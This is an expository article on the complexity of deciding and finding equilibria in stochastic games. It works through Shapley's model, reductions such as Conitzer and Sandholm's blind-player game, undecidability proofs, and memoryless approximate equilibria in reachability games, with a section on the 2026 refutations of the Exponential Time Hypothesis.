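# How Hard It Is to Find Equilibria in Stochastic Games

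## Stochastic games, equilibria and the complexity classes that measure them

In a stochastic game, several players move through a set of states over many rounds. In each round, the players choose actions and collect payoffs. The game then moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend on those actions. Economists use such games to model pricing and advertising, and biologists use them to model fisheries. Many stochastic games have equilibria, which are sets of plans, one per player, where no player gains by changing only their own plan. The difficulty of deciding whether a particular kind of equilibrium exists, or of finding one, ranges from problems with fast algorithms to problems no algorithm can solve, and it often depends on small changes in the rules.

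### Shapley's model

In *Stochastic Games* (1953), Lloyd Shapley defined the model for two players with directly opposed interests. The game has finitely many states. In state k, player 1 picks an action i and player 2 simultaneously picks an action j. Player 2 pays player 1 the amount a(k,i,j), which may be negative. The game then either stops, with probability s(k,i,j), or moves to state l, with probability p(l | k,i,j). Shapley required the stopping probability to be positive in every state and for every pair of actions.

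If s is the smallest stopping probability and M is the largest payment in absolute value, the expected total that changes hands is at most M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + … = M/s. The expected payoff is therefore finite, even though the game has no fixed last round.

Because one player's gain is the other's loss, the game is zero-sum, and Shapley proved that each state has a value: an amount that player 1 can secure on average and that player 2 can hold player 1 down to. The values solve one system of equations, with one equation per state:

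v(k) = val[ a(k,i,j) + Σ p(l | k,i,j) · v(l) ]

The sum runs over all states l, and "val" is the value of the one-shot game whose payments are in the brackets. The equation also gives a procedure, which starts with a guess at every state's value. In each state, it adds the expected guess for the next state to the current payment, solves the resulting one-shot game, and takes that game's value as the new guess. This update is called the Bellman operator.

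*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis 2021) explains why the update has exactly one fixed point. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. The value of a one-shot game changes by no more than the largest change in any of its entries, and the future enters each entry with total weight at most 1−s, so after one update the guesses differ by at most (1−s)d. Repeated updates shrink the difference toward zero. At the fixed point, each player can play optimally by using an optimal random mix for the current state's one-shot game, without remembering the past.

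Most later work replaces the stopping probability with a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward in round t is multiplied by γ^(t−1). The two are equivalent, because a game that stops with probability 1−γ after every round reaches round t with probability γ^(t−1). *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) states the general version, called general-sum, in which any number of players each have their own rewards, so their interests may conflict or agree.

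In a reachability game, each player has a target set of states, and the player's payoff is the probability that the play ever visits that set. A visit counts the same however late it happens, and the play may go on forever. Shapley's shrinking argument then fails, because the future is no longer weighted by a factor below 1. For example, a state whose only action leads back to itself has the equation v = v, which every number solves.

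Shapley's games are concurrent, meaning that the players move at the same time. In a turn-based game, only one player chooses in each state. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* treats the Markov decision process, the standard model of one person making decisions under chance, as a turn-based game in which only one player ever has a choice.

### Strategies and equilibria in a two-state game

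Hansen and Nie recall an example by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman in which each of two players controls one state and has two actions there. The following numbers define a game of this form with discount factor 3/4.

| State and owner | Action | Next state | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, player 1 | keep | A | 1 | 0 |
| A, player 1 | send | B | 0 | 3 |
| B, player 2 | keep | B | 3 | 1 |
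| B, player 2 | send | A | 0 | 0 |

A strategy specifies what a player does after every possible history of play. In general, it can depend on the whole history. For example, player 1 might send only if play has so far spent more rounds in A than in B, which requires an unbounded counter. A finite-memory strategy uses a fixed amount of memory, such as the single bit player 1 needs to alternate between keeping and sending. Both of these examples are pure, meaning they never randomise. A stationary (or memoryless) strategy depends only on the current state but may randomise, for example "in A, send with probability 2/3". A positional strategy is pure and stationary, for example "in A, always keep".

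A Nash equilibrium is a profile, one strategy per player, in which no player can gain by switching alone to any other strategy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε that way. Hansen and Nie require the condition to hold from every starting state, and the example shows why. Suppose player 1 always keeps and player 2 always sends. Starting from A, this is an equilibrium, because player 1 would lose by entering B and player 2 never has to move. Starting from B, it is not, because player 2 would rather keep and collect 1 forever, which makes the plan to send an empty threat.

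The game has no positional equilibrium that holds from every starting state. If player 1 always keeps, player 2 earns nothing in A and so prefers to keep in B. But then player 1 gets a reward of 3 each round in B, and so prefers to send. Once player 1 sends, player 2 gets a reward of 3 on each visit to A, and so prefers to send the play back. Player 1 then earns nothing by cycling between the two states, and so prefers to keep again.

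In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12, which makes each player indifferent between the two actions. For player 2 in B, keeping forever is worth 1/(1−3/4) = 4. At these probabilities A is worth 16/3 to player 2, so sending is worth 3/4 × 16/3 = 4 as well. If player 1 instead sends with probability 0.7, player 2 can gain about 0.05 by always sending. The profile is then no longer an exact equilibrium, but it is still an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.06.

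### Existence, payoff and search

The same game illustrates three tasks that are easily confused. The first two are yes-or-no questions. Does the game have a positional equilibrium? It does not. Does it have a stationary equilibrium that gives player 1 a payoff of at least 5 from state A? It does not, because the only stationary equilibrium gives 4. The third task is to find a stationary equilibrium, and the answer is the pair 2/3 and 5/12.

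Fink and Takahashi proved that every finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, so deciding whether one exists is trivial. Finding one is still difficult, because their proofs don't show how to do it quickly. Their result also doesn't settle the payoff question, since a game may have many equilibria and only a few may meet the demand. Complexity theorists sort problems into classes to describe how hard each task is.

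### The classes

P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Theorists compare problems using reductions, which are fast translations from one problem to another. For example, suppose we want to know whether a crowd contains ten people who are all strangers to each other. If we turn all strangers into acquaintances and all acquaintances into strangers, the question becomes whether the new crowd contains ten people who all know each other, so a fast method for the second question also answers the first. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

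NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. A satisfying assignment is the proof. Every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, so 3-SAT is NP-complete.

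coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Whether a formula comes out true under every assignment is one of these, since a single failing assignment settles the matter. A few problems have short proofs on both sides, among them Condon's simple stochastic games, which are two-player turn-based reachability games with coin tosses.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and coNP. One PSPACE-complete problem involves a game in which two players take turns fixing the variables of a formula, the first trying to make it true and the second trying to make it false. The problem is to decide whether the first player has a winning strategy.

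The class ∃R (the "existential theory of the reals") captures the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. For example, x² = 2 has a real solution, but x² = −1 does not. Such systems can encode 3-SAT, since x(x−1) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1, so ∃R contains NP. It is itself contained in PSPACE. Stationary equilibria can be described by these systems, because if we treat the probabilities in a stationary profile as unknowns, the requirement that no player gains by deviating becomes a set of polynomial conditions on them. Hansen and Nie built three-player discounted games whose only stationary equilibrium involves irrational numbers, so it cannot be written exactly as a list of fractions for a checker to read.

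PPAD is a class of search problems rather than yes-or-no questions, and its defining problem is End of the Line. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem using a directed graph with one vertex for each of the 2^n strings of n bits. The input describes the graph with two small circuits, S for "successor" and P for "predecessor", and an edge runs from u to v exactly when S(u) = v and P(v) = u. Each vertex therefore has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, so the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated points. The all-zeros vertex has an outgoing edge and no incoming one, so it starts a path. The task is to find any other vertex that starts or ends a path.

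Such a vertex must exist, because a path in a finite graph has to stop somewhere. It is also easy to check by running the two circuits and counting the edges. But the obvious way to find one, following the path from the start, may take close to 2^n steps, which for n = 300 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The problem of finding *some* other end defines PPAD, while finding the end of the particular path that starts at all zeros is PSPACE-complete, as Deng and colleagues note.

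Two papers, one by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and one by Chen, Deng and Teng, together showed that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-complete, which made PPAD central to game theory. A one-shot game is a stochastic game with a single state, so the hardness carries over to stochastic games. The related classes PLS, CLS and UEOPL rest on other arguments for why a solution must exist.

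NP-hardness is a poor measure of the difficulty of finding an equilibrium that always exists and is easy to check. Suppose someone could reduce 3-SAT to this problem, so that any equilibrium of the resulting game revealed whether the formula was satisfiable. The game for an unsatisfiable formula would still have an equilibrium, which would be a short, checkable proof that the formula has no solution. NP would then equal coNP, which few theorists believe. Deng and colleagues therefore consider it highly unlikely that finding a stationary equilibrium of a discounted game is NP-hard. PPAD-hardness, the alternative, is weaker evidence of difficulty. If P equalled NP, every PPAD problem would become easy, but a fast algorithm for PPAD problems would not settle whether P equals NP.

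### What NP-hardness promises after October 2026

A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and it does not rule out methods that work well on the games people meet in practice or methods that find approximate answers. It is also only a lower bound on difficulty, since some NP-hard problems are far harder than anything in NP.

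Whether P equals NP is still open. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for thinking they differ. Many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for satisfiability, and a single success would make every problem in NP easy. He finds the second reason more convincing and calls neither a proof. He had drafted the argument two years earlier, alongside similar beliefs about other problems that were supported only by failed attempts. By November 2026, AI systems had overturned three of those beliefs, which supports his caution.

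In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time at least 2^(cn). ETH is much stronger than P ≠ NP, and it lets researchers derive specific time bounds from reductions, including reductions to games. If a reduction turns a formula of size n into a game of size at most 10n, then under ETH no algorithm can solve games of size N in time 2^(o(N)), where the exponent grows more slowly than N.

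OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on October 26, 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that its algorithm decides 3-SAT in time about 2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)) and also counts the satisfying assignments. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model had found on October 16. That proof is machine-checked in Lean. A month later, Cook (2026) pointed to a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

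The saving is slight. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the factor log log n / √log n is 1 at n = 65,536 and still 3/4 at n = 2^64. But the factor tends to zero, which is enough to make ETH false, so a reduction from 3-SAT can no longer give an exponential lower bound through ETH.

NP-hardness results still hold, because they never depended on ETH. Equilibrium problems in NP also don't automatically become faster to solve. Lance Fortnow points out in his October post that the algorithm brings nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same limitation applies to any game problem whose translation grows that much.

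Slightly weaker lower bounds also hold if another conjecture is true. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, use the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that satisfiability on inputs of length L has no algorithm that runs in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this, since their exponent grows more slowly than n but faster than any power n^(1−ε). Brunner and colleagues prove that reductions still yield bounds under this hypothesis. If a reduction squares the size of the instance, ETH used to exclude time 2^(o(√L)), and the Satisfiability Hypothesis excludes 2^(O(L^(1/2−ε))). Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers some of the old bounds from a different assumption, roughly that finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph gets steeply harder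 as k grows.

All of these bounds are conditional. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that nobody can yet prove strong lower bounds for general computers without assumptions. The safe conclusion about NP-hard equilibrium problems is therefore that they have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

### The cases

In 2021 Deng and colleagues could name only two relevant results on the complexity of general-sum stochastic games, shown in the first two rows below. A memoryless ε-Nash equilibrium always exists in the games covered by the second result, so its hardness must come from a question about more than whether such an equilibrium exists. "Undecidable", in the third row, means that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every game.

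| Game model | Equilibrium notion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic games with several players | Pure Nash equilibrium | PSPACE-hard to decide whether one exists |
| Concurrent reachability games | Memoryless ε-Nash equilibrium | Always exists; NP-hard once the question asks for more |
| Turn-based games with many players and payoffs at terminal states | Nash equilibrium with required payoffs | Undecidable for pure strategies; NP-complete for positional ones |
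| Discounted general-sum games | Stationary ε-Nash equilibrium | Always exists; PPAD-complete to find |
| Condon's simple stochastic games | Optimal positional strategies | Always exist; in NP and coNP; polynomial time since autumn 2026 |

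## Deciding whether a pure-strategy equilibrium exists

Every finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, but the players may have to randomise to play it, so a pure-strategy equilibrium may not exist. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every move can be beaten, so whatever moves the two players choose, at least one would do better by switching.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, proved that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a stochastic game has a pure Nash equilibrium. This holds even for two-player games that have no chance moves and are symmetric, meaning that the players could swap places without changing the game. To their knowledge, it was the first PSPACE-hardness result about the existence of a pure equilibrium. The earlier result that generalised Go is PSPACE-hard doesn't imply theirs, because a stochastic game would need a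 separate state for each of exponentially many board positions.

### Playing blind

The players in Conitzer and Sandholm's games never see the current state, each other's actions or the payoffs they have collected. The 2003 paper calls such a game "invisible", and the 2008 journal version, *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, calls it "unobserved". The players know the rules and the starting state, and they can count rounds. The equilibrium condition applies only from that starting state.

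A blind player has nothing to react to, so a pure strategy is an infinite list of actions fixed in advance. If the game also has no chance moves, the two players' lists determine the state in every round, so in a pure equilibrium both players always know the current state. But neither can respond if the other deviates, and the proof relies on this.

### Periodic satisfiability

The proof is a reduction from periodic satisfiability, a version of the satisfiability problem with infinitely many periods. Each of n variables has a separate copy in every period 0, 1, 2 and so on. The input is a single list of clauses, which can contain variables from the current period ("now") and the following period ("next"). The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values to all the copies satisfies every clause in every period.

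Here is a small example with two variables, x and y:

1. x now, or x next
2. not x now, or not x next
3. not x now, or y next

Clauses 1 and 2 force x to alternate between true and false. Clause 3 forces y to be true whenever x was true in the period before. One solution makes x true and y false in even periods, and x false and y true in odd periods. Now add another clause:

4. x now, or not y now

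In the period after x is true, x must be false and y must be true, which violates clause 4. The longer list therefore has no solution. It is still easy to satisfy in any single period, for instance with x and y both false now and x true next.

*Pinwheel Scheduling is PSPACE-Complete* (Fotakis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a search for a cycle. Each of the 2^n assignments to the variables is a point, and an arrow runs from u to v if the clauses hold with u now and v next. A solution is an infinite walk along the arrows. Since there are finitely many points, the walk must visit some point twice, and the stretch between the two visits can repeat forever. With all four clauses above, every walk ends at "x false, y true", which has no outgoing arrow.

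The cycle may be extremely long. For example, the clauses can make the n variables count in binary from 0 to 2^n − 1 and then start again, so with 30 variables the shortest solution takes more than a billion periods to repeat. The problem therefore isn't obviously in NP, because a solution may have no short description for a checker to read.

The problem is in PSPACE, because an algorithm can guess the cycle one step at a time while storing only the starting point and the current point. By Savitch's theorem, the guessing can be removed with a modest increase in memory. Orlin (1985), in *The Complexity of Dynamic/Periodic Languages and Optimization Problems*, explains why the problem is also PSPACE-hard. The variables of one period can record a program's entire memory at one step, and the clauses can force the next period to record its memory at the following step. When the program accepts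 its input, the record returns to the first step. A step counter with a fixed maximum prevents the program from running forever without accepting. An infinite solution therefore exists exactly when the program accepts.

### Turning the clauses into a game

Given m clauses on n variables, Conitzer and Sandholm build a game in which both players have the same actions: "true", "false", and one action for each clause. Play starts in a loop of n states, s₁ to sₙ. Playing "true" or "false" in state sᵢ sets the variable xᵢ for the current period, so an infinite sequence of these actions assigns a value to every variable in every period.

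In s₁, a player can instead challenge the opponent by naming a clause, in effect betting that the opponent's assignment violates that clause in the current period. Play then leaves the loop and passes through a chain of 2n − 1 checking states, one for each remaining variable of the current period and each variable of the next. It then enters a final state R and stays there forever.

| State | Actions | Next state | Payoff |
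|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Both play truth values | s₂ | 0 to both |
| s₁ | One player names a clause | First checking state | Challenger gets −1 if the opponent's value for x₁ satisfies the clause, otherwise 1 |
| s₁ | Both name clauses | R | −1 to both |
| s₂ to sₙ | Any | Next state in the loop | 0 to both |
| Checking state | Any | Next checking state, then R | Challenger gets −4 if the opponent's value satisfies the clause, otherwise 0 |
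| R | Rock-paper-scissors | R | Very small win or loss |

The game has a separate chain for each pair of clause and challenger, which makes n + 2m(2n − 1) + 1 states. The discount factor is (1/2)^(1/(2n+1)), so a payoff keeps more than half its value over 2n rounds. A loss of 4 anywhere in the chain therefore outweighs a gain of 1 at the start.

No pure equilibrium can reach R. In each round there, at least one player could do better against the opponent's fixed move by changing only their own action in that round. The opponent would never notice, so the rest of the game would go on as before. Since every challenge leads to R, no pure equilibrium includes a challenge in s₁, and both players earn 0 in any pure equilibrium.

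Suppose the clauses have a solution, and both players play it. Changing a few truth values affects neither the states nor the deviator's payoff, so the only deviation that matters is a challenge. The opponent's assignment satisfies every clause in every period. If x₁ satisfies the clause the challenger names, the challenger loses 1 immediately. If a later variable satisfies it instead, the challenger gains 1 and then loses more than 2 after discounting. The stakes in R are too small to make up for either loss, so the two assignments form an equilibrium.

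Suppose the clauses have no solution. Then whatever list player 1 uses, some clause fails in some period. Player 2 can name that clause at the start of the period, collect 1, and get through the chain without losing 4. Because player 1's moves are fixed in advance, player 2 can copy them in R and get at least 0 per round. The challenge is therefore profitable, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

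### The two-variable example

With clauses 1 to 3, the game has 21 states, each player has five actions, and the discount factor is about 0.87. Under the solution above, both players repeat the actions true, false, false, true. Suppose player 2 names clause 2 in a period when x is true. Player 1 plays "true" for x, which doesn't satisfy "not x now", so player 2 gets 1. Player 1's next action sets y, which isn't in the clause. Player 1 then plays "false" for x in the next period, which satisfies the clause, and player 2 loses about 4 × 0.87² ≈ 3.03, for a total of −2.03.

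The table shows the result of every possible challenge, with payoffs discounted back to the round of the challenge.

| Clause named | When x is true and y is false | When x is false and y is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1: x now, or x next | −1 | −2.03 |
| 2: not x now, or not x next | −2.03 | −1 |
| 3: not x now, or y next | −1.64 | −1 |

Play reaches R four rounds after the challenge. If the stakes there are 0.1, winning every round from that point on is worth about 0.44, less than the smallest loss in the table.

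With clause 4 added, the same lists no longer form an equilibrium. Player 2 can name clause 4 in round 3, when x is false and y is true, and collect 1 without losing anything later. Player 1 could prevent this by making y false in that period, but clause 3 would then fail in the previous period, and player 2 could name it in round 1. If player 1 gives x the same value in two consecutive periods, clause 1 or clause 2 fails. Player 2 therefore has a winning challenge against every list player 1 could choose.

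### Finite, one-shot and Bayesian games

Conitzer and Sandholm also show that the problem remains NP-hard if the game ends after n rounds. They reduce from ordinary satisfiability. The n rounds give a single truth assignment, a player can name a clause only in round 1, and payoffs are not discounted. The challenger loses 2 for each later variable that satisfies the clause. To rule out equilibria that contain a challenge, the reduction replaces the endless rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 to the challenged player for each action that satisfies the clause. That player then satisfies the clause whenever possible, so the challenger would have done better to play a truth value.

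The difficulty drops from PSPACE to NP because a strategy is now a list of only n actions. If the game has no chance moves, a pair of these lists can serve as a short proof that an equilibrium exists. We can check it by finding each player's best reply to the other's list, which is the best path through a graph with one node for each state and round. The problem is NP-complete for these games. Chance moves make the check hard, because finding even a single blind player's best plan is then NP-hard, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis noted.

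In a one-shot game, it is easy to decide whether a pure equilibrium exists, because an algorithm can check every cell of the payoff table. The hard questions are about equilibria with particular properties when the players may randomise. For example, Conitzer and Sandholm show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium. Their construction also uses challenges. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, both players can randomise evenly over its n true literals (variables or negated variables), and each gets an expected payoff of n − 1. A player can instead challenge the assignment by naming a clause, which gives a payoff of 0 against a literal in the clause and n against any other literal. On average, a challenge therefore gives at most n − 1 if the assignment satisfies the clause, and n if it doesn't. The one-shot game encodes the assignment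 in the players' probabilities, rather than in the sequence of rounds as the stochastic game does.

The one-shot game always has one other equilibrium, in which both players choose a default action and earn a tiny amount ε. An algorithm that always found an equilibrium with at least a thousandth of the best possible total payoff would therefore solve satisfiability.

In a Bayesian game, each player has private information, called a type, and a pure strategy specifies an action for each type. With ten types and ten actions, a player has ten billion pure strategies, so checking every combination is impractical. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete for these games, by a reduction from set cover, the problem of deciding whether k sets from a given collection can together contain every item. In the reduction, each player has k types and can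 therefore choose k sets. A player can also name an item, which gives a payoff of 3 against a set that lacks the item and −3k against a set that contains it. Choosing a set gives a payoff of 1 against another set, so naming an item is profitable only if none of the opponent's sets contains it. The equilibrium problem is in NP because a strategy contains one action per type, and a checker can test each type separately.

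### Games in which the players can see

Conitzer and Sandholm describe their problem as PSPACE-hard "even if the game is unobserved". Their proof also covers the general class of games in which players may have any amount of information, since that class includes games with blind players. It doesn't show that the problem is at least as hard when the players see everything, though the word "even" might suggest this, because the reduction fails for fully informed players.

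The four-clause game shows why. If both players can see the state, they can play any truth values in the loop and plan to respond to a challenge by satisfying the clause that the challenger names. Each clause includes a variable that the opponent sets after the challenge, so a challenger now loses at least 1.6 before the play reaches R. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium, although no assignment satisfies all four clauses. The reduction works only because blind players must commit to an assignment before anyone tests it.

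When the players see everything and there are no chance moves, the difficulty depends on their goals. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games*, prove that deciding whether a game has a pure equilibrium with payoffs in a given range is NP-complete when players care about their long-run average reward. The players can punish a deviation forever once they see it, and the rounds before the punishment don't affect the average. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (2015) also contains an NP-completeness result for players who each have several target sets to reach. Bhaduri (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, shows that deciding whether there is a pure equilibrium that meets a welfare condition takes polynomial time if each player wants to visit a target set infinitely often, but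 is PSPACE-complete if a player's success can depend on exactly which states are visited infinitely often.

A pure equilibrium always exists in some games where the players see everything. Thuijsman and Raghavan proved this for turn-based games with long-run average rewards and no chance moves. It also holds for Condon's simple stochastic games, where both players have pure optimal strategies.

### Randomised and approximate equilibria

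If blind players can randomise, an equilibrium always exists. Nash's theorem guarantees this for finite games, and the theorem extends to infinite games with discounting because distant rounds count for so little.

Allowing small errors also weakens the result. In Conitzer and Sandholm's construction, each period of delay multiplies the value of a challenge by a factor between 0.71 and 0.76. A clause that first fails in period 20 is therefore worth less than 0.01 to a challenger at the start of the game, and any assignment that satisfies the clauses for the first 20 periods gives a pure ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.01. For example, the clauses could make the variables count up to a billion and then allow no next step. The game would have no exact pure equilibrium, but it would have a pure 0.01-equilibrium in which the players start counting from zero. The proof therefore doesn't show that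 finding approximate pure equilibria is PSPACE-hard.

### How much harder than PSPACE?

Conitzer and Sandholm give no upper bound, so the general problem could be much harder than PSPACE. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) studies a related problem in games that end with probability 1 whatever the players do. The problem is to decide, up to an error ε, whether there is a pure equilibrium whose payoffs meet given requirements. It can be solved in exponential time and is PSPACE-hard even for turn-based games.

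The problem may be harder when limited information is combined with chance moves. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), it is undecidable whether a team has a joint plan that reaches a required payoff in a game with no last round, when its members share one payoff but each see only part of what happens. This doesn't settle Conitzer and Sandholm's problem, because a team's plan differs from an equilibrium between players with separate interests, but it is a reason to doubt that the general version lies in PSPACE.

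Requirements on payoffs can make the question undecidable even when the players see everything. Consider turn-based games with coin tosses, in which each player wins or loses when the play reaches a terminal state. The problem is to decide whether there is a pure equilibrium in which a particular player wins with probability 1. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) proved a version of this problem undecidable using games with nine players, and *On Pure Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Das, Krishna and colleagues, 2015) reduced the number to five.

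Both proofs turn a two-counter machine into a game. Such a machine is a simple program that can add 1 to either of two counters, subtract 1 from it, or test whether it is zero. These machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can always tell whether one will run forever. In the game, player 0 has to simulate the machine. At each step, the game moves to a test of counter 1 with probability 1/4, to a test of counter 2 with probability 1/4, and otherwise to the next instruction. In a test, player 0 reports the counter's value by going around a loop that many times. Each pass multiplies the chance of staying in the loop by 1/2 for counter 1 and by 1/3 for counter 2.

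The other four players check player 0's moves, in two pairs that take turns. At each step, one member of the current pair can quit for a payoff of 2/3 and the other for a payoff of 1/3, and player 0 loses if either quits. If both continue, their chances of winning add up to 1, so one of them gains by quitting unless those chances are exactly 2/3 and 1/3. The chances stay at these values throughout the game only if player 0 updates both counters correctly. Player 0 can therefore win with probability 1 in a pure equilibrium exactly when the machine runs forever.

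Ummels and Wojtczak used a separate group of four watchers for each counter, but Das and colleagues found that one group can check both. An error in counter 1 changes the watchers' chances by a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, and an error in counter 2 by a fraction whose denominator is a power of 3. Two such fractions, each smaller than 1, can cancel only if both are zero, so errors in the two counters can't cancel each other out.

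The problem stays undecidable for five players if the strategies can use only finite memory. To prove this, Das and colleagues add a third counter, based on the prime 5, that goes up by 1 at every step, and let player 0 win if the machine halts. Simulating an endless run now takes unlimited memory, so a finite-memory equilibrium in which player 0 surely wins exists exactly when the machine halts. They leave open whether the original problem becomes decidable if player 0 only has to win with a given probability below 1.

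## Memoryless approximate equilibria in reachability games

The undecidable problems above involve strategies whose memory has no fixed limit. Memoryless strategies are much simpler, so a computer could guess one for every player and then check that nobody gains by deviating. This is difficult in reachability games because a player may have no best strategy, and near-best strategies may need probabilities too small to write down.

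### A guard with one snowball

A runner hides behind a wall and wants to get home. A guard with a single snowball stands in the way. In each round, the runner hides or runs while the guard waits or throws.

| | Guard waits | Guard throws |
|---|---|---|
| Runner hides | Another round follows | The guard has no snowball left, and the runner gets home |
| Runner runs | The runner gets home | The snowball hits the runner, who loses |

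Suppose the runner runs with probability p in every round. If the guard throws in some round, the snowball hits with probability p. If the guard never throws, the runner eventually runs and gets home. The runner therefore wins with probability at least 1 − p, which is 99% when p = 0.01.

No strategy guarantees that the runner wins with probability 1, even with unlimited memory. If the runner never runs, the guard can wait forever. Otherwise, there is a first round in which the runner might run, and the guard can save the snowball for that round. The runner can therefore get arbitrarily close to the game's value of 1 but never reach it. A smaller p also makes the runner wait longer. With p = 0.01, the runner stays behind the wall for 100 rounds on average if the guard never throws.

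Everett studied this game in 1957. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman later classified winning states in *Concurrent Reachability Games* by how certain the player can be of reaching the target. From some states, the player can always reach the target without randomising. From others, a randomised strategy reaches it with probability 1. From the rest, as in the snowball game, the player can only make this probability arbitrarily close to 1. Their algorithm finds all the states of value 1 in polynomial time.

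Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015) note in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* that a profile in a two-player zero-sum reachability game is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both strategies are optimal. The snowball game has no exact equilibrium because the runner has no optimal strategy, but it does have approximate ones. For example, if the runner runs with probability 0.01 in each round and the guard always waits, the runner wins with probability 1, and the guard could gain only 0.01 by throwing.

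The guard's aim here is to keep the runner from ever getting home, which is a safety objective because the play must avoid certain states forever. If the guard only wanted to hit the runner, the game would have an exact equilibrium in which the runner always hides and the guard throws immediately. The runner would get home, and the guard could not hit a runner who always hides.

### Borrowing equilibria from games that stop

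A three-player concurrent reachability game from 1997 has no memoryless ε-Nash equilibrium when ε > 0 is small enough. This contradicts a theorem that Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński published in 2004, which states that every concurrent reachability game, with any number of players, has a memoryless ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε > 0. The statement is true for two players with opposed goals, where it follows from Everett's work.

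The proof adds a small chance λ that the game stops after each round. This gives a discounted game, which has a stationary equilibrium by Fink's theorem. As λ shrinks, the discounted game gets closer to the original, so its equilibrium should become an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

This works for the snowball game. With λ = 0.0001, the runner's equilibrium probability of running is about 0.01, the square root of λ. Even if the guard never throws, the runner leaves the wall after about 100 rounds. The chance that the game stops before then is about 1%, so the added stopping chance hardly affects the result.

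### Three players in a ring

In Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze's 1997 game, three players each choose in every round whether to wait or quit. If nobody quits, the round repeats. Otherwise the game ends with the payoffs below, which are the original payoffs divided by 3. A payoff of 1/3 means that a chance move sends the play to the player's target with probability 1/3, so this is a reachability game.

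| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Only player 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only player 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Players 3 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players form a ring in which 1 comes before 2, 2 before 3, and 3 before 1. Each player does best when the player before them quits alone.

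Suppose player 2 quits with probability q in every round and player 3 with probability r. Quitting gives player 1 a payoff of (1 − r)/3. Never quitting gives r(3 − 2q) / (3(q + r − qr)). When r is strictly between 0 and 1, the two payoffs are equal only if q = (2r + r²)/(1 + r²), which is larger than r. Player 1 is therefore willing to randomise only if player 2 quits more often than player 3. By the same argument, player 2 randomises only if player 3 quits more often than player 1, and player 3 only if player 1 quits more often than player 2. These three conditions can't all hold.

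A profile in which some player doesn't randomise is not an equilibrium either. If player 3 never quits, player 1 does best to quit immediately. Player 2 then waits and collects 1, which leaves player 3 with 0, so player 3 would rather quit. If player 3 always quits, player 1 does best never to quit, and the same argument applies with player 1 in player 3's place. The game therefore has no exact memoryless equilibrium. A limiting version of the argument shows that it also has no memoryless ε-Nash equilibrium for small enough ε.

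The proof idea fails because the players quit too rarely. With a stopping chance of λ per round, the game has an equilibrium in which each player quits with probability about λ. In the original game, these strategies give each player about 4/9, but a player who switches to never quitting gets about 1/2, and this gain of about 1/18 does not shrink with λ. In the snowball game, the runner acts long before the game is likely to stop, whereas here the chance of stopping is always about as large as each player's chance of quitting, so stopping never becomes negligible.

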